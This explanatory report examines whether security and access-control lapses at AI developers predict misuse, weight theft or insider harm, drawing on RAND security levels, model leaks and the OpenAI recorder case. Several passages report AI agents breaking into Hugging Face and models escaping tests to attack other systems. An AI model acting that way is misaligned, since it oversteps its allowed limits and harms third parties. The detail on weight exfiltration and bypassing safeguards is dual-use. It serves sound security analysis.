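# Do security and access-control lapses at AI developers predict later misuse?

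## What the question asks

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic protect their models with much the same measures as other technology companies, including restricted storage, staff permissions and activity logs. Sometimes these measures fail or are missing. The question is whether developers with such lapses later see more misuse of their models, and more theft or spying by insiders, than developers with stricter controls. A link is plausible, and researchers have measured a similar one among ordinary companies, but nobody has yet measured it among AI developers.

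Evidence from outside AI development is decent but indirect. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2023) reviewed 18 studies of whether particular security measures are associated with fewer incidents, smaller losses or fewer insurance claims at real organisations. In one of these studies, the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven measures with insurance claims. Tight management of administrator accounts was associated with the second-largest reduction in claims, and logging and monitoring with the fourth-largest. Both measures have close counterparts at AI developers. But Marsh looked at one measure at a time, so its figures can't separate the effect of a measure from other differences between firms that adopt it and firms that don't, which is the main source of difficulty in this subject.

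### The terms

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, warn that someone who stole the weights would have a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. The developer's filters and account bans work on the developer's own servers, which a thief doesn't need.

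A pharmacy helps illustrate the other terms. Custody is control over where copies of the weights are kept and who can read or move them. In a pharmacy, this means keeping morphine in a locked cabinet and controlling who carries the key. RAND grades custody on five security levels, by how capable an attacker it could withstand. Access control is broader. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, it covers granting or denying requests to use information or enter a building. A pharmacy's badge system, for example, might admit a pharmacist to the dispensary but not a cleaner. Logging, based on NIST's definition of a log, means keeping a record of events within an organisation's systems and networks, much as a pharmacy records each withdrawal in a register. Unlike stolen morphine, which leaves a gap on the shelf, copied weights leave the originals in place, so the log may hold the only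 trace of the theft.

A lapse is a failure to have or to apply a control like these, whether or not anyone exploits it.

Misuse is harmful or unauthorised use of a developer's models or systems, such as a fraudster using a chatbot to write scam letters. Insider harm is theft, spying, sabotage or leaking by someone to whom the organisation gave access, such as a pharmacy technician who steals tablets. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes another example, in which a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

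Definitions of an insider vary. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. *Defining Insider Threats*, published by the US government's cyber agency, CISA, covers anyone who has or ever had authorised access, and it includes accidents, such as mistyping an email address and sending a business document to a competitor. A developer that switched from the first definition to CISA's would report far more insider incidents even if its staff behaved the same.

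AI agents make harms harder to classify. Martin and Mercer note that their definition also works for AI with "entity" in place of "person". In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. This involved neither betrayal by an employee nor misuse by a customer. Anyone counting harms has to decide in advance how to classify such cases, to avoid choosing whichever category best suits their argument.

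### Three explanations of a link

If lapses and later harms occur at the same developers, there are at least three explanations, and they call for different responses.

The simplest explanation is that the lapse lets the harm happen, as when someone leaves a cabinet open and morphine is stolen from it. According to NDTV, anybody who could access OpenAI's code could also see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. A spy on the staff could therefore have read those details. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. If this explanation is right, fixing the lapse prevents harm.

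The lapse may instead be a symptom of poor management, which causes harm in other ways. The security firms Arete and Cyentia, in figures that Woods and Seymour discuss, found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor login (a second proof of identity on top of the password) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of victims without it. Multi-factor login does not help a company rebuild its files, so Woods and Seymour suggest that companies that use it tend to be better at security in general, and therefore better at recovering. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety record, makes a similar argument about the company's rogue agents. In DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, he blames both bad security and "sloppy model training practices", but he holds the training responsible for the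 models' tendency to attack things, which better passwords would not change.

The remaining explanation is that a third factor causes both the lapses and the misuse. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, told the same reporters that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect of a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors. Such growth can leave gaps in security, and it can also bring in more users who might misuse the product and more staff to vet. Being a valuable target matters too. OpenAI's spokesperson describes the company as one of the most targeted organisations in the world, and Woods and Seymour note that financial firms suffer many attacks despite investing in the best controls. Size can outweigh everything else. In a study covered by the same review, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues found that the number of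 addresses and domains a web-hosting company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and that adding tens of security indicators explained another 3%.

A single incident can fit more than one of these. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and prosecutors charged one of its engineers with planting it. NDTV reports that several former employees were not surprised, because staff had complained about security for years. Their best-documented complaint was about wide access to code and documents, which does not explain how a recording device got into a conference room. But a court filing alleges that the engineer also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel to Saudi Arabia, and broad access may well have helped him do that.

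Only the first explanation, that the lapse lets the harm happen, gives a reason to expect that fixing the lapse would reduce harm. Under all three, a lapse can still be a useful warning sign, even if fixing it would not prevent the harm.

### An example with 100 organisations

This example uses 100 imaginary organisations, followed for a year. Twenty have a lapse at the start, such as a shared administrator password. Twenty are growing fast.

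| Organisations | Number | Harmed within the year | Share harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-growing, with the lapse | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Fast-growing, without it | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Slower-growing, with the lapse | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Slower-growing, without it | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| All with the lapse | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All without it | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| All | 100 | 18 | 18% |

The base rate is how often the harm occurs in the whole group over a stated period, here 18% in a year. The relative risk is the rate of harm among organisations with the lapse divided by the rate among those without it. Here it is 30% ÷ 15% = 2, so an organisation with the lapse is twice as likely to come to harm. If the lapse caused the difference, we would expect changing the password at all 20 organisations with the lapse to prevent about three of their six harms.

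They would prevent none. Among the fast-growing organisations half come to harm with or without the lapse, and among the slower ones a tenth do, again with or without it. The relative risk within each group is exactly 1. Fast growth is a confounder: it affects both the lapse and the harm, and so makes them move together without one causing the other. (Half of the fast-growing organisations have the lapse, against one in eight of the rest.)

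An outsider who can't see growth rates could still use the lapse as a warning sign, but someone who already knows how fast each organisation is growing would learn nothing more from it. Even for the outsider it is a weak sign, since 14 of the 20 organisations with the lapse came to no harm that year, and 12 of the 18 that did come to harm didn't have the lapse.

Real base rates can be much lower than 18%, which makes this problem worse. Woods and Seymour report that the insurer At-Bay had claims from 0.19% of firms that ran Microsoft Exchange, an email server, and from 0.07% of firms that used Google's cloud email. The relative risk is about 2.7, higher than in the table, yet about 998 of every 1,000 firms that ran Exchange made no claim.

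### Why the lapse has to come first

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, used a government survey of Israeli firms, with 993 in the final sample. In the initial analysis, firms with a full set of six basic precautions, including strong passwords, up-to-date software and encryption, were almost 10 percentage points *more* likely to have had an incident, even after allowing for size and industry. Firms buy protection after an attack, and firms that attackers target more buy more of it, so this result doesn't show that precautions cause incidents. The survey recorded firms' current precautions and the attacks they had handled over the past twelve months, so many of the precautions may have come after the attacks.

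To account for which came first, the precautions or the incidents, Gandal and colleagues used a directive that had pushed firms to take precautions. Israel's cyber authority issued it in June 2017, and 384 of the firms reported carrying it out in full. The analysis used only the differences in precautions associated with carrying out the directive, a method economists call an instrumental variable. Precautions were then linked to fewer incidents instead of more. For the riskiest firms, large ones with high revenues that sell online and use cloud services, having all six precautions cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

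That is probably the best single piece of evidence that basic precautions work, but it is still fairly weak. The p-value is 0.09, so the result could plausibly be due to chance. The survey also counted attacks that firms fended off, which helps to explain the base rate of 46%, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm from it. A deeper worry is that the method works only if the firms that followed the directive don't differ from the others in some other way that keeps attackers out. Gandal and colleagues treat following it as a mark of vigilance, and argue that vigilance protects firms through the precautions. But a vigilant firm may also be better run in ways that a list of 20 precautions misses, in which case some of the drop from 80% to 42% is due to good management.

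The backwards result is common. Woods and Böhme's *SoK*, a review of studies of cyber harm, shows how simple statistics can make more security spending, or even installing updates, look like a cause of break-ins. Studies that account for threat and exposure find that security matters.

So a lapse counts as a prediction only if someone recorded it before the harm. Investigators who arrive after a break-in search everything, and they nearly always find something: an old password, a missing log. They might find the same at a company that nobody attacked, but nobody pays them to look. (Detection bias adds to this, because a developer with poor logs may never notice the harm at all.)

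A dated record showing that the lapse came first isn't quite enough either. DT Next reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and that the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible. But the emails became public after the attack, when reporters had good reason to look into OpenAI's security. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, and similar warnings may or may not exist at those companies, or at developers where nothing went wrong. Without a count of those warnings, we can't calculate how often a warning is followed by harm. A fair test would collect warnings from every developer before anyone knew which of them would come to harm.

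### Who would use an answer

An insurer setting premiums wants to know which developers will cost it money, but does not need to know why. However, lapses may stop predicting losses once the insurer charges more for them. If a lapse is only a symptom of bad management, developers can fix the lapses the insurer checks for without improving their management.

A board deciding whether to hold back a model for three months of security work needs to know whether lapses cause later misuse. So does a regulator that plans to require every developer to close a particular gap. Neither can rely much on existing practice for insider risk, since Martin and Mercer observe that many of the usual ways of managing staff risk have only limited evidence behind them.

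Auditors would need to know which lapses to put at the top of their reports. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety and security claims, and that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full findings. Their scheme treats deliberate misuse of a model and theft of a model as separate categories of risk. An auditor could assess both well and still not know whether poor security predicts misuse. For now, auditors have a more basic problem, which is getting the information. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rest on public information, and that a developer that does give assessors access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings. An insurer might therefore be unable to see lapses even if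 it knew exactly which ones to look for.

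## Weak custody of model weights

Weight theft is the most direct route from a security lapse to misuse, because the thief has the whole model and the developer can't take it back. It is also the least documented route. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed that an outsider stole a leading developer's weights, and the two well-known leaks involved copies that the developers had given out themselves. The case for treating weak custody as a warning sign therefore rests mostly on how a theft would work and on what security experts think is likely.

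### From a copy to misuse

Copies of a model's weights can exist in several places. RAND (2024) lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installations where another organisation runs the model. Cloud companies hold copies too. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, as available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Versions for US national security work run on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret material.

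An online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies whose computers hold them. It also argues that Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to withstand corporate spies at those companies, and probably couldn't. Someone from Anthropic replied under the post that the policy didn't cover this threat. The reply may settle what Anthropic had promised, but it doesn't change how exposed the weights are.

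Most staff who work with a model only need to prompt or retrain it, which they can do through a program that doesn't let them copy the weights. RAND recommends such programs even for people authorised to access the weights. Some of its experts insisted on authorising a few dozen people at most, while others thought this limit unnecessary or unworkable. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights.

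A thief can copy model weights through a stolen login, a software flaw, a bribed employee or a forgotten backup. The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights, which take up terabytes for the largest models. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could move a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes 18 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice. Anthropic has limits of this kind. However, RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits, and some considered them both ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

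According to RAND, the holder of a copy also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The holder may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), so a million words of scam letters would cost under $7. Training GPT-4, by comparison, reportedly cost $78 million. A very large model still needs a rack of specialised chips, so a state or a well-funded gang could probably use a stolen copy more easily than a lone fraudster.

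Stolen model weights don't include many of the developer's safeguards. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models have identical weights. Fable 5 has filters that block a broader range of dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5. The thief would also escape the developer's logs and its checks for suspicious patterns across many requests. A model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, so the thief would get that too, but could weaken it with further training.

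The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 and shut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors had not stolen the weights. If they had, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the models by shutting off their access.

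### How RAND grades custody

RAND's framework starts with 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, which range from guessing passwords to military takeover. It groups them into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising logins, undermining the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less protected copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and attacks through people, including bribery, extortion and planted job candidates.

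RAND sorts attackers into five classes, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. A developer reaches a security level if it could probably withstand the matching class of attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
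| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND lists the minimum measures for each security level (SL). SL1 includes an access log. SL2 adds monitoring of where copies of the weights are, and SL3 adds copy-resistant programs and a programme against insider threats. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

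The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector in a single operation against an average tech company with basic security. RAND then assigned each measure against a vector to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company worried only about criminals could reasonably ignore those vectors.

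Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave no numbers. RAND describes the resulting scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. Opinions converged on SL1 and SL2 but differed widely on the highest levels. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

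RAND looked for real cases of each attack and found them for the vast majority of the vectors. These cases show that the attacks can work, but not that developers at SL2 lose their weights more often than developers at SL3. Nobody has tested the levels against incident rates, and nobody could without confirmed thefts. RAND says it relied on experts because most advanced attacks never become public, so a count of known attacks would understate the danger. That is a good reason to ask experts, but the lack of public cases also makes their answers hard to disprove.

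Prediction is also difficult because the experts agreed more about which measures belong in each level than about which measures matter most. An auditor who finds a measure missing can't tell from the framework how much the risk has increased. Counting the missing measures doesn't help much either, because a developer with excellent security everywhere else can still lose its weights through one forgotten copy.

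### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In late 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It based the grade on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, and Reuters couldn't verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' security practices, said on the record that the two were "not even fully" at SL3, Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She added that better protection would mean isolating systems and restricting staff access, which could slow work on the models.

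Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to cooperate on the problem. OpenAI, according to the Greek news site Newsit, replied that the security of its models was one of its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI. Neither company disputes the grade in these accounts.

For Anthropic, the grade also fits what the company has published. Its February report describes protection against most attackers without state backing, but not against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. They include the employees best placed to take the weights. RAND's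 SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic would struggle to claim that it fully meets SL3. In August the company repeated that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said it believed that no leading developer had reached the level required.

Anthropic has published more than a grade. The February report lists ten controls, including the traffic limits, hardware login keys and hourly renewal of privileged logins, but outsiders can't judge how well they work. According to ai.rud.is, the public version of the August report also lists ten controls, but omits caveats on six of them without identifying which six. There may be good security reasons for this, but anyone comparing developers from public documents would be comparing the controls they intend to have, not how well those controls work.

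(If the grade is right, the two companies are also too alike to show whether a higher level goes with fewer thefts.)

### Two leaks

By RAND's count, a leading model had leaked beyond recall at least once by 2024, and perhaps twice. Neither leak was a break-in.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later a copy appeared on the message board 4chan and spread from there. Presumably one of the approved recipients leaked it. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

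An anonymous account posted the other model, Miqu, on Hugging Face in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. He blamed the leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

These cases are slightly odd tests of custody because Meta and Mistral had both chosen to give complete copies to outsiders, after which their own passwords and logs could do little. If there was a lapse, it was in trusting the recipients. A security grade for Meta's own servers would not have predicted the LLaMA leak, but the number of outsiders who held a copy might have. Staff who steal documents or record meetings also misuse access they were given, but they usually take information about a model rather than the model itself.

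Nobody seems to have traced a serious crime to either copy. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a leaked model runs on the holder's machine, sends no usage data to the developer, and produces text that looks like any other. Mensch said the leaked copy of Miqu carried a watermark, but a watermark in the file helps identify who leaked it, not who later used it to write scam letters.

Later releases made tracing harder still. In July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA leak, Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. If police had found machine-written scam letters that August, they would probably have needed the fraudster's computer to establish that the letters came from the leaked model rather than Llama 2. Miqu's output would be even harder to trace, because Mistral built Miqu from Llama 2.

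Even tracing a fraud to a leaked model wouldn't settle whether the leak caused it, because the fraudster might have been able to download an equally good model. The harm from a leak therefore depends on how far the leaked model is ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone may download. One writer, on ai.rud.is, considers the open-weight GLM 5.3 about as capable as the restricted Mythos 5. If that is right, a theft of Mythos 5 would add little to what criminals can already do. Otherwise, the thief would have an advantage until open-weight models catch up.

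Open release also complicates any comparison between developers. RAND excludes published models from its framework because guarding one copy of the weights is pointless when they are already public. A deliberate release isn't a lapse, but it removes the same safeguards as a theft. A study that ignored open releases could therefore rate a developer's custody as perfect even if criminals were using its models without restriction.

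### Reading a record of zero

No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights seems to have become public. The closest case is a second-hand account in TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Researchers who studied data-centre security say they learned of an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. They don't name the company or say that the stolen property included weights.

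Theft of model weights may be rare because it is difficult. The files are huge, developers limit outgoing traffic, and a thief needs expensive hardware to use the largest models. If criminals had stolen a leading model, we might expect them to publish it or sell access to it, and customers and journalists would probably notice. The public learned of LLaMA and Miqu because the leakers posted them. The lack of recorded thefts is therefore decent evidence that criminals have not stolen a leading model to publish or sell.

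The lack of reported thefts is much weaker evidence against theft by a state, which would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret and use the model privately. RAND notes that most operations by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that discovered a theft might not announce it either. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a policy framework that classes the unauthorised removal of weights as a "critical safety incident". If a law required developers to report such incidents, an absence of reports would be stronger evidence that no thefts had occurred, although it would still not rule out thefts that nobody noticed.

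The record is also short. If five leading developers each suffered a theft once every five years on average, we would expect three thefts over three years, but there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. So a rate almost that high is compatible with an empty record. If only one theft in four becomes public, the rate could be four times as high, nearly one theft per developer per year, and the record could still be empty. These numbers are illustrative, and one real case would change the estimate a great deal.

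Thieves may also have had an easier option in distillation, which means sending a model large numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. This transfers some of the model's abilities without access to its weights. According to an article in Just Security, Google found a growing number of such attempts against its Gemini models, and in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors. If distillation counts as theft, then some thefts are on record, though it produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy.

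In its August report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as developers check their customers more strictly and defend against distillation. A developer that tightened its customer checks without improving custody of its weights might then face more attempted thefts. Better access control would then appear in the data to cause attacks, as precautions at first appeared to do among the Israeli firms.

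We can't calculate a relative risk from this evidence. No thefts have been confirmed at developers with either strong or weak custody, so the ratio would be zero divided by zero. I think weak custody makes theft more likely, since each step of the route is plausible and similar attacks have succeeded at well-defended organisations, including Google, Microsoft and US intelligence agencies, but we can't estimate how much more likely from the record.

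## Broad internal access and insider harm

Insider harm at AI developers is better documented than theft of weights. The two main cases involve Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted in January 2026 of stealing documents on behalf of China, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer charged over the hidden recorder. Ding copied information about systems that Google had let him see for his work, and Alfozan allegedly used a room he had no permission to enter, so neither case is a simple example of broad access leading to harm.

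### How access accumulates

Access tends to grow because staff have reasons to ask for it and nobody has much reason to take it away. Suppose an engineer joins a team that prepares training data and gets access to its files. She then moves to a team that makes models run faster and gets access to that team's files too. Her old colleagues still have questions about her code, so they leave her old access in place. After four such moves, she can read five teams' files but needs only one team's. A chat channel open to the whole company also lets staff read more than they need, starting the day someone creates it.

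Least privilege is the rule that each person gets only the access their job requires. A company has to keep checking who still needs what, because people's needs change when they change jobs. Compartments extend the rule to whole projects, so that staff on one project can't access the others. In the pharmacy, the person who prepares cancer drugs would have no key to the morphine cabinet.

Some invented numbers show what this can and can't do. Suppose that each employee has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of leaking whatever he or she can reach. A secret open to 50 people then has about a 5% chance of leaking within the year, and a secret open to 1,000 people has about a 63% chance. However, compartments don't make anyone more honest. A company with 1,000 staff should expect one leaker a year with or without them, though with compartments the leaker gets away with much less. A study that only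 counted insider incidents would therefore miss most of the benefit. (Compartments also do less against a spy who knows what he wants, because he can apply for a job on the right team.)

Research firms resist these rules partly because a researcher who can read about another team's failed experiment doesn't have to repeat it. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract staff and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs. Competition is another reason. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Researchers also notice every day how a restriction hinders their work, but they don't see the thefts it prevents.

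### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

RAND followed its work on model weights with a framework for protecting "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers methods for training a model, improving it after training and running it efficiently. It excludes the weights and anything already public.

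A developer can keep weights on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them. These measures do little to protect know-how, which may exist simultaneously in code, a design document, a chat thread and the memories of a dozen researchers. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as simple as the attention mechanism, which underlies the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

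Several of the report's 44 attack vectors therefore have little to do with computers. The experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, and the report warns about employees who accidentally reveal information in conversation or at conferences. Its main remedy is to compartmentalise information, with stricter rules at each of five insight security levels. The first two levels are largely ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. The top two may require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which conflict with how most researchers like to work.

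Stolen know-how is harder to misuse than stolen weights, because a thief with a training recipe still needs computing power, data and engineers to build a model. For a well-equipped rival, the recipe may be worth more than the weights in the long run, because it can improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A fraudster would have little use for such a recipe, except for techniques for improving finished models, which are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a downloaded model.

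The framework has much the same limits as RAND's earlier one as evidence about prediction. It draws on 20 experts, ten who attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who took part remotely. They judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible, and RAND combined their answers into five-point scores. The report does not rank the measures within a level or estimate the damage from any particular theft. It gives good reasons to expect broad access to be dangerous, but it does not estimate how often such access leads to harm.

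### The warnings at OpenAI

Reuters based its account of OpenAI on five unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said some staff were already raising security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees argued to senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

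In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its best model. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. The breach illustrates the problem with broad access, since an intruder who gets in as any one employee can read every channel that is open to all of them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the intrusion, he shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner has said he only shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment. Anyone counting cases of insider harm at OpenAI might therefore have to decide whether to include his, even though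 he gave the best-known warning about such harm.

The complaint about wide access to code was more specific. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository. For years its sheer size and complexity may have put off some thieves, but AI agents can now search through that much material. Staff also worried about research notes kept on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code. (Reuters heard a separate complaint about internal test environments that had gone without regular security reviews.)

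OpenAI disputes how serious this was. It says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories and that the shared one does not contain model weights or critical details of its models. One of Reuters's sources agrees that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. Another person said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of a new security effort, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto it. The company's spokesperson said that its recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively".

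### The recorder in the conference room

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. About 13 months later, according to the FBI, he began asking an internal AI tool which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company met outside partners. Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he then allegedly chose a conference room that only executives and their assistants could book. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) adds that he had no authority to enter the room or take part in meetings there.

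On 30 September OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind the room's television. The company concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded Alfozan near it on ten days that month. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him looking behind the television. The FBI arrested him four days later. The recorder's circuit board sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

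Prosecutors later said in a filing that his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. They said many included discussion of "what may be trade secrets". The recordings ran to more than 160 hours and covered at least one meeting with a foreign government, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. If the recorder was planted on 28 September, recordings from earlier in the month must have come from another device or an earlier visit. OpenAI may therefore have missed several weeks of eavesdropping before staff found the recorder in what Antena 3 describes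 as a routine check.

Alfozan's purpose is much less clear. Prosecutors say that he was in frequent contact with people in the Saudi government, and that a member of the royal family tried to recruit him for an AI venture. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they have suggested that he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to Saudi Arabia and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. The indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting conversations, but not with theft of trade secrets or espionage.

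He has pleaded not guilty, and the claims about his conduct remain allegations. In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on 24 November, however, they said they had certainly found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing on that request was set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His trial was then due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to ask for a delay.

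### Did the warnings predict it?

Staff warned that OpenAI's secrets were easy to take, and prosecutors say that an employee later took some. The warning came true in general terms, but its details match the alleged theft less well.

| Lapse | Did staff warn about it? | Is it part of the alleged route? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees could find sensitive information unrelated to their work | Yes | Yes, through an internal AI tool |
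| Research notes were on Slack and GitHub | Yes | Perhaps: he allegedly asked the tool for context on a Saudi visit, such as Slack messages |
| One repository held most of the code | Yes | No |
| An employee could enter an executive room without permission | No known warning | Yes |
| The room had no camera | No known warning | Yes |

The allegations about the internal AI tool best match the staff complaints about broad access. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used the tool to ask about OpenAI's dealings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a Fortune report, says that investigators also alleged access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs". If his job gave him no reason to see that material, this is the kind of access that staff had complained about. However, he was OpenAI's only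 Saudi employee, according to Antena 3, and colleagues might have wanted his help with Saudi visitors. An investigator would need to know what his job required before classifying this as a lapse.

Even if a lapse clearly matched the later harm, fixing it might not have prevented that harm. With a more restrictive search tool, Alfozan might have struggled to learn when the Saudi delegation was coming, but he could probably have found out where executives met by walking around the building. A lock that opened only for executives and their assistants would have been a more direct obstacle.

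The warnings about stored information better match two other events. In the 2023 intrusion, a hacker took details about GPT-4 from channels that everyone at OpenAI could read. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository that staff had worried about. They reported what they had found and OpenAI thanked them, so this was a demonstration rather than a theft. In both cases broad access made an outside break-in worse, but neither shows that broad access predicts deliberate harm by employees.

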